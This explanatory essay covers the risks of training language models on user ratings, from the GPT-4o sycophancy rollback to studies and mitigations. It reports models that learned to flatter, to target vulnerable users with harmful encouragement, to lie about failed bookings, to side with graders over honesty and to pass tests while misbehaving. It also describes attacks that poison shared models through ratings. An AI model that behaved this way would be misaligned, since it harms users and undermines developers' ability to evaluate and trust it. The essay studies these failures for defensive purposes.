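OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. This update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users, and it also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish the weights or measure how much each change contributed.

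A small calculation shows how this can happen suddenly. Suppose the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.3, while the thumbs signal favours the flattering answer by 0.5. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer wins when

$$0.5w > 0.3(1-w), \quad \text{that is, when } w > 0.375.$$

Below that weight, the honest answer still earns more reward, so the thumbs signal may look harmless in tests. Several small changes that each slightly weaken the main reward's influence can then combine to push the thumbs signal's relative weight past the threshold.

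OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the same approval that the update had trained the model to win. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

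By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem from early usage and feedback. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

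### Singling out users who can be manipulated

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it doesn't show the effect of training on approval alone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested that effect in a controlled experiment. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. Simulated users gave its responses a thumbs up or down, KTO updated the model on these ratings, and the cycle repeated. The table shows what the model learned in four kinds of conversation.

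| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience in the short term | To leave out the drawbacks |
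| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad responses. The researchers then changed the conversations about personal problems so that most users rewarded sound advice, while a small group rewarded encouragement. The backstories of this group made them seem gullible or dependent on the assistant. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could recognise them even when their backstories didn't describe them as gullible.

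Ratings from the other 98% of users didn't prevent this, because their conversations looked different and a model earns more approval by treating the two groups differently. Average results would hardly reveal the problem either. If the model gave harmful advice to all of the 2% and to nobody else, the overall rate of harmful advice would be just 2%.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, and neither was reliable. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training set, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which is harder to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model. Adding safety data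 improved some of these scores without fixing the behaviour.

The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful responses, but it doesn't measure how many such users exist. The researchers wrote the simulated users' tendencies themselves, and they concede that the user who enjoys the harmful activity is unrealistic. An assistant also doesn't get a written backstory for each real user, although one with a memory of past conversations may know a good deal about them.

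### A dispute about paid annotators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training on human feedback made models better at convincing real people, who had 3 to 10 minutes to evaluate each answer, without making the answers more correct.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious flaws in the code. In one task, the model answered questions about a story, but the software cut the story so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. With a newer language model, and with the full story given to both it and the reward model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

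The replication covered only one of the experiments and none of the tests with people. The newer model also showed no sign of gaming the reward when the shortened stories were restored, although it learned little, so the missing text can't explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that honesty can be the easiest way to earn a reward if the learner can find the right answer and the grader can check it.

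This doesn't undermine the case against training on user approval. Chandna and colleagues accept that the problem has occurred in production systems that learned from users, and Carroll also co-led the experiment on manipulation. A user's messages can reveal what that particular person likes to hear, which is information a model usually lacks about a paid annotator.

### Learning to please the grader

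An assistant that wants to help and one that only pursues approval behave identically as long as helping earns approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. According to one set, the automatic grader prefers a behaviour $f$ and the developer prefers the opposite. The other set reverses the two preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy shows the behaviour, the measure is

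$$R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{developer prefers } f).$$

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% if they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

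The researchers saw a similar trend across 14 sets of coding tasks, where the documents concerned harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks. The later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers. Choices between authorities other than the grader changed much less.

The study covers one training run, mostly on coding, and its grader is a program. Nobody has yet run this test on an assistant that learns from ratings, where the user is the grader. If such an assistant developed the same trait, it would aim for a thumbs up even when it knew the user needed something else. It might also do well on any test it recognised as a test, which would make a good score less reassuring.

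### When a few ratings change everyone's model

The users discussed so far rated in good faith. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user with no special access can use ratings to change how a shared model responds to everyone. The changes included false claims and unsafe coding habits.

A large user base offers limited protection against malicious ratings. Their effect depended mainly on how many there were, and adding many more honest ratings did little to dilute it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest ratings mostly concern other subjects, so they don't counteract the false claim. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check could miss the damage. False claims spread much less when the model answered in its own words than when it chose between given answers. The experiments used small open models, and commercial services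 may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test.

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't remove the risk. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) studies agents that revise written instructions after seeing how their attempts scored. If someone corrupts the scores, the harm can persist in those instructions.

A developer can choose a training method that limits each person's influence. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves such a limit for its own method. It bounds the probability that malicious preferences change the final model, and this bound is proportional to the number of malicious preferences divided by the square root of the dataset's size. With four times as much data, an attacker therefore needs about twice as many malicious preferences to reach the same bound. The proof doesn't cover KTO or DPO, the methods that Hillel and colleagues tested. Capping the ratings counted from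 each account is simpler, but it fails if one person can open many accounts.

### Waiting for the outcome

Delayed feedback is the remedy for flattery with the best direct evidence. Liang, Hu and colleagues had the simulated customer give feedback after choosing what to buy and learning the outcome, rather than straight after the conversation. A language model simulated the outcome, for example whether the product met the customer's needs. The assistant can still raise false hopes, but this no longer leads to better feedback, because its claims don't affect the simulated outcome.

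The researchers tested the resulting assistants on 200 real people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate reactions | Trained on reactions after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
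| Customers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that the two assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, although one of them misled its customers into bad purchases. Someone running an A/B test on these ratings alone could miss that difference.

Liang, Hu and colleagues studied an easy case, since a product either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. Their training data also came from a language model that compared two conversations, and a deployed assistant doesn't get such comparisons. Real outcomes may take months to appear, and many users won't come back to report them. Some services can observe outcomes without asking users, as Cursor does when it checks whether the agent's edits stay in the codebase.

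### Giving ratings less influence

A developer can also keep immediate ratings but limit their weight. Meta's tests with hearts give this some support, since the helpfulness score fell less at a weight of 0.1 than at 0.3. After a failed experiment, the *CharacterFlywheel* developers went further and stopped using predicted thumbs as a direct reward, keeping them only as one of several scores for choosing among candidate responses.

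Users often skipped the thumbs up after a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs-up clicks, like hearts, tended to come at the end of a conversation. The predictor could also score well just by recognising the kinds of request that get the most praise.

Using ratings only to rank candidates probably reduces the harm without removing it. Shapira and colleagues prove that picking the best-scoring of several responses also amplifies any fault common among high-scoring responses. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a user's false belief. In the shopping example, a penalty of 0.21 would cancel the false answer's advantage. To apply the penalty, the developer has to detect both that the user is wrong and that the response agrees. The researchers haven't tested their version in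 training.

Adapting the assistant separately to each user would keep one person's malicious ratings from affecting everyone else, but it could make flattery worse because the assistant would learn exactly what each person likes to hear. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to increase with user-specific models, and OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but neither has run the experiment needed to settle the question.

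### Checks before each update and what users catch

A separate evaluation helps only if it measures the fault that training encourages. GPT-4o passed many offline tests, and the manipulative models passed public tests for sycophancy. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged responses from the conversations used in training, because general tests may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have those conversations.

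The best argument for hands-on checks is that human testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o. But a company that releases a version every five hours can't have experts chat with each one at length. It would have to rely on automatic tests for most updates and bring in people less often, perhaps to compare the current version with one from several weeks earlier so that they can notice gradual changes.

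The case for live feedback is that real users complain when an agent cheats, whereas cheating may raise its score on a fixed test. Jackson and colleagues therefore see each exposed trick as a bug report. Users can also catch what automatic judges miss. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues added creative writing to their simulated errors, their judge favored revisions made without the user's feedback even more.

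This argument is convincing for failures that users notice, but much weaker for those they don't. Users will complain about code that doesn't run, and two days of wide use exposed GPT-4o's flattery after the A/B test had missed it. But the Claude users who had come to believe something false were more likely than average to give a thumbs up, so a developer relying on them to report the problem would have received positive ratings instead.
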